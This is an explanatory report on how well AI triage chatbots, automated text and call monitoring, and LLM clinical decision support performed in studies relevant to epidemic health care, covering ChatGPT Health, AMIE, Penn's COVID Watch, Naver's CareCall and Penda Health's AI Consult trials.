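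The team ran the messages through the ordinary web interface on 9–11 January 2026 and logged the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies.

That figure rests on 64 answers about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
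|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 13 of 16 missed | 15 of 16 missed |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 missed | 0 of 16 missed |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in someone breathing fast suggests that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case, it sometimes named the condition correctly but still advised waiting, citing normal potassium and kidney results. The extra data made its advice less safe here, although across the whole test it was more accurate with measurements.

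During peer review the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the right answer all 128 times. It made errors when an illness was getting worse but did not yet look dramatic, as often happens with COVID-19.

Errors in the mildest cases matter at least as much for staffing. Of 128 answers to people who needed only to stay at home, 65% told them to see a doctor. When the messages included no test results, the share was 95%. One of these cases was a viral sore throat with a mild fever, the sort of complaint that prompts many calls during an epidemic. ChatGPT Health over-triaged it 13 times in 32, and the study's totals imply that all 13 were among the 16 messages without test results. At that rate, 10,000 people with sore throats and no test results would seek about 8,000 appointments.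 One invented case is weak evidence for a rate, but it should concern any service that hopes to reduce its doctors' workload.

Race and sex made no significant difference, but the swaying remark did in borderline cases, where 13% of answers shifted with it, compared with 3% without it. In an epidemic, such a remark could be "it's only what everyone else has got."

### Does the 52% hold up?

OpenAI objected that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", as its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026). According to a fuller account of the objection in Medical Economics, users answer follow-up questions and add context, whereas the study had the model judge a single message. This describes the test accurately, since the prompt required the model to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information.

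The journal's reviewers had made related points in the paper's peer-review file. One thought that people in a true emergency would call an ambulance rather than consult a chatbot. Another noted that two conditions are very few, and that 16 variants hardly amount to 16 tests if most of the changes barely affect the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people with emergencies will use the tool because it is free and available to anyone at any hour. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier and less complete information. That doesn't follow, since a real conversation can also include follow-up questions about what is missing.

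Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out the 16 variants and changed the form of the question and answer instead. Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes varied threefold:

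| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

Most of the free-text "misses" were less alarming than they sound. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also converted the free-text answers into letters, and they usually scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the advice rated 20 of 23 answers safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

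An earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for the group's own asthma case in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The format can therefore hide good advice or make mediocre advice look better, and 52% is not the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results do not show that it is safe. Every model they tried had trouble with the asthma patient who supplied no measurements.

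Their defence of the conditional answers also assumes normal demand for care. About 60% of the free-text replies made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. "See someone today, or go to the emergency department if it gets worse" is sensible advice when a clinic has a free slot. In a surge, the same advice may send everybody to the emergency department, or leave people waiting at home who cannot tell that they are getting worse.

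Weilnhammer and colleagues tested a broader sample of emergencies, all of them psychiatric. They gave 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency to 15 chatbots, 14 of them released between March 2025 and March 2026, and did most of the runs in late March 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency runs (5.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 16%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

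Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 97% were too urgent, and they were right about only a fifth of the patients who needed an assessment within a week. They would catch most emergencies but also send clinics a lot of work that could have waited. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a clinic could not rely on their stated confidence to decide which cases to pass to a nurse.

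### The gap between a model alone and a person using it

All these tests give the model the facts it needs. The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and contained everything a clinician would need. Someone with a fever and a headache is more likely to type a line or two.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised study, gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Some had an LLM to help, and the others used whatever source they liked. The models, all from 2024, did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people using them did worse than the models alone and no better than the people without them.

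Participants in the Oxford study left out details that mattered, and they often failed to pick the good suggestion from a reply that also contained poor ones. For example, a man with early ketoacidosis might write that he feels sick and thirsty but not mention that he has run out of insulin. The model lists a stomach bug, dehydration and, third, a problem with his blood sugar. The third is right, but he has had a takeaway and settles on the stomach bug. A nurse would have asked about diabetes and then told him plainly what to do.

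They were acting out a script, and a person in real pain may describe it better or push harder for an answer. But illness can also make people worse at explaining themselves, as Ali's last call to NHS 111 showed. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that the real test of such tools is triage with actual patients, where human clinicians still do better.

Better instructions to the model can close part of the gap. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 American adults who used Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026 to prepare for a doctor's appointment. They all talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for some it had only minimal instructions, while for others it followed a set sequence, partly like a question tree, that began by gathering the patient's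 circumstances. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading judged 67% of the structured conversations comprehensive, compared with 51% of the others.

The task was preparation, so the trial provides no evidence about missed emergencies, but two of its results are relevant to triage. People abandoned about 42% of the conversations, and an unfinished triage conversation may leave a sick person with no advice. Patients' ratings were also not significantly related to clinicians' ratings, so a service cannot use satisfaction scores to judge the quality of its advice.

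### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE has come closest to triaging real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 adults who had booked urgent-care appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess between April and November 2025. Each typed to AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, after which the researchers switched to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow.

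A physician watched every conversation live over a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed because of the AI, or asked to end the session, or if the advice looked dangerous. No conversation had to be stopped. That is encouraging, but a tool that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would still get through 100 without a stop about one time in twenty. The supervising physician did add something three times, once to correct a date. The other two times, the physician asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency and clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, which a triage tool has to get right.

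AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the correct one for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was correct for 56%. A panel of doctors determined the correct diagnoses from the patients' records eight weeks later. Doctors who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which was which, rated them about equal in overall quality and found no significant difference in safety. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

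AMIE made its diagnoses without a physical examination, which counts in its favour. But the clinicians had AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, and only 27% of those who answered the survey said they had not had time to read the material. The clinicians' opinions were therefore not fully independent of AMIE's, and some of their good diagnoses may have come from its list.

For triage, the bigger limitation is who took part. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE could find the one person in thirty who should be in an ambulance. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental-health complaints, did not have English as their main language, or had only a phone to type on. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, over half of whom were above 60.

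The arrangement did not reduce the need for staff either. A board-certified physician supervised each conversation live and talked to the patient afterwards, and another clinician then saw the patient as usual. That was right for a first study, but a clinic in an epidemic would have to replace live supervision with a cheaper check, such as having a nurse read transcripts and ring back the worrying cases. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether that would be as safe.

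### Services that take real calls

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina has put a voice agent, software that talks with callers, on its phone line. In the pilot, calls routed directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. This result comes from real patients rather than vignettes, but it measures only where calls went first. A caller who speaks to the agent and then to a nurse no longer counts as a direct call, even if the nurse spends just as long on the problem. To work out the net effect on staff time, Duke would need to count the nurses' total hours on the phone, including time spent on cases the agent passes to them.

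Measuring safety requires a separate count of callers who did not reach a nurse and soon afterwards went to an emergency department. Cancer patients are a demanding group to triage because a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency that symptom checkers miss. But a cancer centre can check what happened to its callers more easily than a national line for a new virus can, because it already knows them and has their records.

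England plans to bring automated triage into the NHS app, which would expose far more people to its mistakes than any of these trials did. The telephone service's coronavirus line left hardly any records in 2020, which suggests that the app should keep them from the start. It can store each conversation along with the version of the software that produced it. The health service could then link those records to hospital admissions and deaths, as researchers did for the Yorkshire callers, and do it every week during an epidemic.

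It would also need to test the app on people the research has mostly left out. Google's app study and the AMIE study were both limited to English speakers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children's care and non-English use among the topics its team wants to study next.

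## Can automated messages and calls watch over infected people at home?

Triage assesses patients at a single point in time. People whom NHS 111 told to stay at home, including the four men whose deaths HSSIB investigated, had to ring again and get through if they got worse. With remote monitoring, the health service contacts the patient instead. The best-studied remote monitoring service, in Philadelphia, probably saved lives, but it also sent more people to hospital.

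### How a text message reached a nurse

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, held its first meeting about COVID Watch on 11 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient 12 days later. It could move that fast because it already had a text-messaging platform and a telemedicine service. Clinicians signed patients up by entering their mobile numbers in the health record, and patients accepted or declined by text.

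For the next 14 days, the software texted twice a day to ask, "How are you feeling compared to 12 hours ago: better, same, or worse?" Anyone who replied "worse" was then asked whether it was harder than usual to breathe. A "yes" alerted a team of nurses, doctors and other clinicians, on duty day and night, who had to contact the patient within an hour, according to *Patient and clinician perspectives of a remote monitoring program for COVID-19* (Chaiyachati, Shea and colleagues, 2023). Patients could also text "worse" at any time.

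After an alert, a nurse made the decisions, using a three-level protocol described in *Remote Monitoring of Patients with Covid-19* (Morgan, Balachandran and colleagues, 2020). Patients who could not finish a sentence went to the emergency department. Those who were breathing harder or faster than usual got a telemedicine appointment within 2 to 12 hours. The rest received advice and monitored their symptoms. In the first weeks, nurses called back after a median of nine minutes, but they never reached 6% of the patients who had triggered an alert.

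For one day, the team also let fever, fatigue, nausea, vomiting and chest pain trigger alerts. The number of calls rose nearly tenfold, but nurses sent no more people to the emergency department, and the team went back to asking about breathing. Penn Medicine's *Text-Based Platform Helps Penn Watch Over COVID-19 Patients Safe at Home* reports that about 2% of patients needed further attention each day. For 1,000 patients, that would mean about 20 calls a day with the breathing question and close to 200 with the added symptoms, so a small change to one question could have overwhelmed the nurses. However, the test lasted only one day, and a call can be useful without leading to an emergency visit.

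The narrow rule also missed people. Morgan and colleagues tracked their patients' visits to emergency departments across the region. They found that 90 patients had triggered an alert within 12 hours of the visit, but 107, more than half, had come without one, either on their own or because another clinician had sent them. About 40% of each group needed a hospital bed. The team did not regard the visits without an alert as failures, because they had always meant the service to supplement the usual routes to care. They could not identify patients who died at home without ever triggering an alert.

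### Deaths with and without monitoring

*Comparative Effectiveness of an Automated Text Messaging Service for Monitoring COVID-19* (Delgado, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) compared enrolled patients with others who had tested positive at Penn between March and November 2020 and could have enrolled but received usual care. Patients under usual care had to seek help themselves if they got worse.

| | COVID Watch (3,488 patients) | Usual care (4,377 patients) |
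|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 3 | 12 |
| Deaths within 60 days | 5 | 16 |
| Of those, deaths outside hospital | 0 | 6 |
| Average days from test to first emergency visit | 6.6 | 8.9 |

COVID Watch patients had 2.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 at 60 days than the comparison group, after adjustment for differences between the groups (uncertainty range 0.9 to 4.0). That would be about one life saved for every 400 people enrolled. COVID Watch patients who needed emergency care arrived 1.9 days sooner, also after adjustment. Patients who received dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces deaths in severe COVID-19, got it about three days sooner.

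The researchers' explanation is that many people were afraid of hospitals in 2020 and the nurses got them there in time. The six deaths outside hospital fit this, but other results fit it less well. Vital signs on arrival and the need for a ventilator did not differ significantly between the groups, so the patients who came earlier were not measurably less ill.

### Who enrolled, and why it matters

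Delgado and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to receive the texts. They adjusted for age, sex, race, income, existing illnesses and past use of health care by weighting patients so that the two groups matched. But they did not know why clinicians had enrolled some patients and not others, who had turned the service down, or how ill people had felt before the test. Someone who agrees to answer two texts a day may already watch their symptoms closely, or live with a relative who would call an ambulance. Such people might have survived more often than other patients even without COVID Watch.

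The timing of enrolment may also have biased the results in the service's favour. Patients joined an average of 1.8 days after their test, but the study followed everyone from the test date. A person who collapsed the day after testing had little chance to enrol and was more likely to count as a usual-care patient.

On the other hand, the recorded differences should have worked against COVID Watch, because its patients were poorer and heavier on average, and more of them had diabetes and high blood pressure. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor would have to raise the odds of enrolment 1.8 times to overturn the result, which they thought unlikely. But a trait like willingness to deal with the health system could plausibly have that large an effect, and the comparison is based on only 21 deaths.

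A similarly promising result at Penn later failed to hold up in a randomised trial. Researchers there used the same platform to text patients who had just left hospital. *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*, a pilot without random assignment, found 41% lower odds of needing acute care within 30 days. mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes* reported that in the randomised trial that followed, with 4,736 patients, 23.9% of those who received texts returned to acute care, compared with 23.4% of those who did not. This service differed from COVID Watch in ways that could matter. It asked a general question about needing help, and staff had a full working day to respond, whereas COVID Watch checked for one danger sign and a nurse rang within the hour. The benefit of COVID Watch is plausible, but the estimate of 2.5 fewer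 deaths per 1,000 could easily be too high.

### More patients per nurse, and more patients in hospital

COVID Watch patients had more telemedicine appointments, emergency visits and hospital admissions than the usual-care group. If the service saved lives, it probably did so by finding people who needed a clinician and would otherwise have stayed at home. Those patients also added to hospitals' work during a surge.

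Morgan and colleagues argued in July 2020 that the cost of a central service like theirs was "an accounting fiction", because the health system would have to care for these patients anyway. The later study counts against this, since some of the extra care would probably not have happened without the texts.

The monitoring needed few staff. At the peak, about seven full-time nurses looked after 1,000 patients around the clock, or roughly 140 patients per nurse. Delgado and colleagues give a lower staffing figure of two to four people for more than 1,000 patients, or 250 to 500 patients each. The two figures are compatible if the second counts only staff on duty at a given moment, because filling one post day and night takes more than four full-time nurses. Neither figure seems to include the emergency staff who received the patients. Phoning 1,000 people twice a day for five minutes each would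 take 167 hours of nurses' time a day, while seven full-time nurses work about 40 hours a day between them.

The service gave family practices some relief. One primary care clinician told Chaiyachati and colleagues that handing over COVID-19 patients left more time for other patients. But the nurses and doctors who took the calls were available because the pandemic had halted their normal work, and Penn had to find another way to staff the service once they went back. A hospital whose nurses are ill or in quarantine may have no spare staff to take the calls.

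Studies of other monitoring programmes leave it unclear whether hospitals should expect more patients or fewer. *Hospitalization Outcomes Among Patients With COVID-19 Undergoing Remote Monitoring* (Crotty, Dong and colleagues, 2022) followed 9,378 people in Wisconsin and found lower odds of admission among those who took part in monitoring. *COVID-19 Home Monitoring After Diagnosis and Health Care Utilization*, from another American health system, found similar rates of emergency visits within 30 days (13.4% with monitoring and 14.5% without). Neither study assigned patients at random, which was also a weakness of Penn's.

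England sent people oximeters, clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip. *Population-level impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme* found no change in deaths across the country after the scheme began, while emergency attendances and admissions each rose by 12%. However, the researchers received data on only 2.5% of eligible people. If so few took part, the scheme could hardly have changed national figures, and the winter wave and a more dangerous variant more likely caused the increases.

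### Adding an oximeter

Like the NHS 111 scripts, COVID Watch could miss people with low blood oxygen who did not feel breathless. They would answer no to its second question, if they reached it. An oximeter might detect their low oxygen. To test this, Lee, Morgan and colleagues randomly assigned 2,097 COVID Watch patients to the usual texts or to the texts plus an oximeter between November 2020 and February 2021 (*Pulse Oximetry for Monitoring Patients with Covid-19 at Home*, 2022). Staff rang patients whose oxygen level fell below 90%, or fell by more than three points to below 95%.

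Among the 1,217 patients with a confirmed infection, those with oximeters spent an average of 29.4 of the next 30 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 29.5 for those without. Admission rates were almost equal, at 7.0% with oximeters and 6.8% without. Five patients with oximeters died, as did three without, but these numbers are too small for a meaningful comparison. The clearest difference was in phone calls with the health system, which averaged 3.3 per patient with an oximeter and 2.4 per patient without. On this evidence, the oximeters added to staff workload with no visible benefit.

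The trial cannot show whether monitoring works, because both groups were monitored. The researchers considered it unethical to leave anyone out. The average number of days at home is also an insensitive measure when most patients never go into hospital. Preventing 1.8 deaths per 1,000, the 30-day benefit in the earlier study, would raise the average by about 0.05 days at most, and the trial's uncertainty range ran from 0.4 days worse to 0.2 days better. Oximeters could therefore have prevented or caused a few deaths without the trial detecting it.

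A fair test of the text messages would have been easiest in the spring of 2020. More than half of the eligible patients in the cohort never enrolled, so inviting people in random order would have created a proper control group. Morgan and colleagues explain that they did not do this because they were in a hurry to reach as many patients as possible. The evidence had hardly improved by April 2022. The review *Remote Patient Monitoring at Home in Patients With COVID-19* found three randomised trials, two of which had only 62 and 150 patients, all recovering after a hospital stay.

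### Automated calls in South Korea

In South Korea, public health centres were already phoning people who might develop COVID-19. In Seongnam, a city near Seoul, about 20 staff were making these calls in March 2020 and could not keep up, according to ETNews. The city asked Naver, the country's largest search company, for help, and within a week Naver's CareCall software was making the calls.

CareCall rang each person twice a day, asked in a synthetic voice about temperature, coughing and other symptoms, and sent the answers to the health centre. Staff then contacted those who reported symptoms. NAVER (2022) reports 1.3 million calls for 18 local governments over two years, with about 3,000 for one local government on its busiest day. The service ended in March 2022, when the government began asking people to ring the health centre themselves if their symptoms changed.

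On its first day in Seongnam, CareCall rang five people. Four answered its questions, and the health centre had to follow up the one the software could not reach (Lee, *Seongnam-si Launches 'AI Care Call Counseling Service' for COVID Active Monitors*). To help the software understand replies, Naver's developers compiled many possible answers to each question and a separate set of examples in regional dialects. Their paper, *CareCall* (2020), reports that the software was also in use in Japan. The call counts do not measure how many people fell seriously ill after telling the software they were fine.

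Nobody has published a proper count of the hours saved. NAVER reports that CareCall reduced the workload of health-centre staff but gives no figure. SK Telecom claimed that its rival service cut monitoring work by about 85%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Quarantine Assistant "SKT 'NUGU Care Call' Surpasses 3 Million Calls"*, but the company had a product to promote. Even so, a large saving is believable, because CareCall took over calls that staff were already making, mostly to people who turned out to have nothing to report. In Philadelphia, many patients would otherwise have received no routine calls, so the software had less existing work to replace.

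### People who do not answer

Two of the five COVID Watch patients who died had never replied to a text. Of the 3,488 enrolled patients, 460 never replied, and their death rate was about 4 per 1,000, compared with 1 per 1,000 among those who did reply. Delgado and colleagues note that the service's apparent benefit grows when they exclude the non-repliers. This is weak evidence that the texts helped, because some people may not have replied because they were very ill, and the study could not exclude similar people from the usual-care group. Some patients told Chaiyachati and colleagues that they had been too ill to answer promptly. Another, who had replied half asleep, thought they had reported breathing trouble by mistake.

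Others could not use the service because it required a phone that could send texts and at first worked only in English, with Spanish added later. Even people who text may send messages the software cannot process. In *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program*, Profka, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a group of patients in Penn's later programme for people leaving hospital whose messages triggered an error 41% of the time. These patients made up about a tenth of those who replied and were older on average than the others. A voice call removes the need to type, and Naver designed CareCall to cope with unclear pronunciation and regional accents.

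Some services sent reminders to people who did not check in, though a reminder is little help to someone too ill to respond. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the United States asked travellers from affected countries to call an automated line every day. Anyone who had not called by 3 p.m. received a text reminder, according to *Check and Report Ebola (CARE) Hotline*.

When a patient doesn't reply, the safest response is to treat the silence as a possible emergency. CareCall tried three times, ten minutes apart, and then emailed the health centre. *Measuring the effectiveness of an automated text messaging active surveillance system* describes a service in the south of Ireland that texted the contacts of COVID-19 patients every day. If they didn't reply, it sent a second message after four hours, and if that also went unanswered, a clinician or nurse phoned. COVID Watch sent one reminder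 to people who had not answered its invitation and dropped them after 48 hours. Phoning all 460 people who did not reply would have added about one call for every call its nurses made to the 434 patients who triggered an alert.

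## Does AI advice help front-line clinicians treat more patients or treat them better?

Automated texts and calls still require a clinician for patients who get worse. In much of Africa, that clinician is usually not a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, do much of the work that family doctors do elsewhere. They see patients of all ages with every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask. Nurses do this work in many other places. When an epidemic removes even a few doctors, clinical officers and nurses have to make more of the hard decisions.

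In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Clinical decision support might prevent some of these deaths by catching mistakes. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where an LLM checks clinicians' notes. It has improved the notes and treatment plans, but it has not measurably improved patients' health or let clinicians see more patients.

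### How AI Consult reads a note

Penda's first decision support, in 2019–2020, was rule-based. Within a year, alongside other quality work, officers' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But the rules covered only some common conditions. In 2024 Penda added an LLM that officers could consult by pressing a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

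The version in both studies below, AI Consult 2.0, has no button. It runs each time an officer finishes a section of the electronic record (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on. The system sends the text so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and include sample alerts. A reply comes back in under three seconds on average, with a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

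- Green appears as a tick and means no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can then leave everything unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed only tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. AI Consult alerted the officer to the untreated anaemia, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

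The software can use only what the officer types. If a child is breathing fast and nobody records it, no alert about pneumonia will appear. Penda therefore made missing vital signs a red alert. It was more lenient about incomplete histories because early versions raised so many alerts about them that officers might have started ignoring alerts.

### Fewer errors on paper

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A group of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 records. From March, after a month of settling in, officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests than officers without it.

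These percentages are relative. The study's figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it, or one fewer visit with such an error in every 14. For diagnosis, the shares were about 35% and 29%. When two doctors rated the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

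A bigger problem is that they judged care only from written records. An officer who listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down looks the same on paper as one who never listened. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement was probably better record-keeping. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

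OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The raters did not know which group each record came from, which guards against the most obvious bias, but a result this favourable to the company needed a test that it did not help run.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported that test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the study and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

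The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from an alert to later patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group the patients were in.

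The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six family physicians registered in Kenya decided which cases counted as treatment failures, also without knowing which group each patient was in.

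| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Patients with a fever of 38 °C or more who got antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The physicians also rated 2,000 records. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

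### How the adjusted result can favour the tool

Slightly more patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it, but the trial's main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 in the tool's favour. The odds are failures divided by non-failures, so when failures are this rare, a ratio of 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures after adjustment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, described a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that decrease appears only in the adjusted analysis, not in the raw counts.

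The raw rates pool all the patients in each group. The adjusted ratio allows for differences between clinics and between officers. An invented example with two clinics shows how the two can point in opposite directions:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 12 of 1,200 (1%) |
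| Both clinics together | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,600 (1.8%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because it was used mostly at the clinic with sicker patients.

The real trial was uneven in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have treatment failures whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it is. A few officers with unusually many failures could have a similar effect. Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates by clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

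The 95% interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients, though on these figures a modest benefit is more likely than harm. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harms.

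### Why better plans did not show up in patients' health

The size of the trial is part of the answer. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a pop-up. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, makes this point in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Doctors found treatment errors in at least half of the visits in the first Penda study, while only about 2% of patients in the second had a treatment failure. Most of those errors cannot have caused harm that was visible within two weeks. For example, giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold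 is an error, but the cold clears up anyway.

Some benefits would also have come too late to be counted. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have gone within 14 days, and the visit might well have counted as a success despite the missed defect.

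The comparison group was also strong. Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback, and officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. All of this would make AI Consult look less useful than it might be in a weaker clinic. But a weaker clinic may not have electronic records for the software to read, or a laboratory to do the tests it suggests.

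### Ignored alerts and automation bias

Advice can help patients only if officers act on it, and in this trial they usually did not follow it fully. The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if that included all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, they considered at least 521 of the other 805 unjustified.

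The physicians saw only the record, however, and an officer may know that the pharmacy has run out of a drug or that the patient cannot pay for a test. Some alerts also irritated officers. One in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. Reasons like these probably account for some of the 71.6%, but are unlikely to account for most of it.

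The earlier study suggests that managers can change this. In the study's first month, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then had managers and respected colleagues coach them, and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which was indistinguishable from no effect, to 13%. The 2026 trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it is a fair test of the software under routine conditions but a weaker test of the advice itself. A health ministry would be unlikely to have coaches to spare during an epidemic.

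Patients can be harmed when clinicians ignore or don't see alerts. During that first month, AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a respiratory reassessment for an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The infant died. The pop-ups were not yet displaying reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen the alerts.

Studies elsewhere have found the opposite problem, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%.

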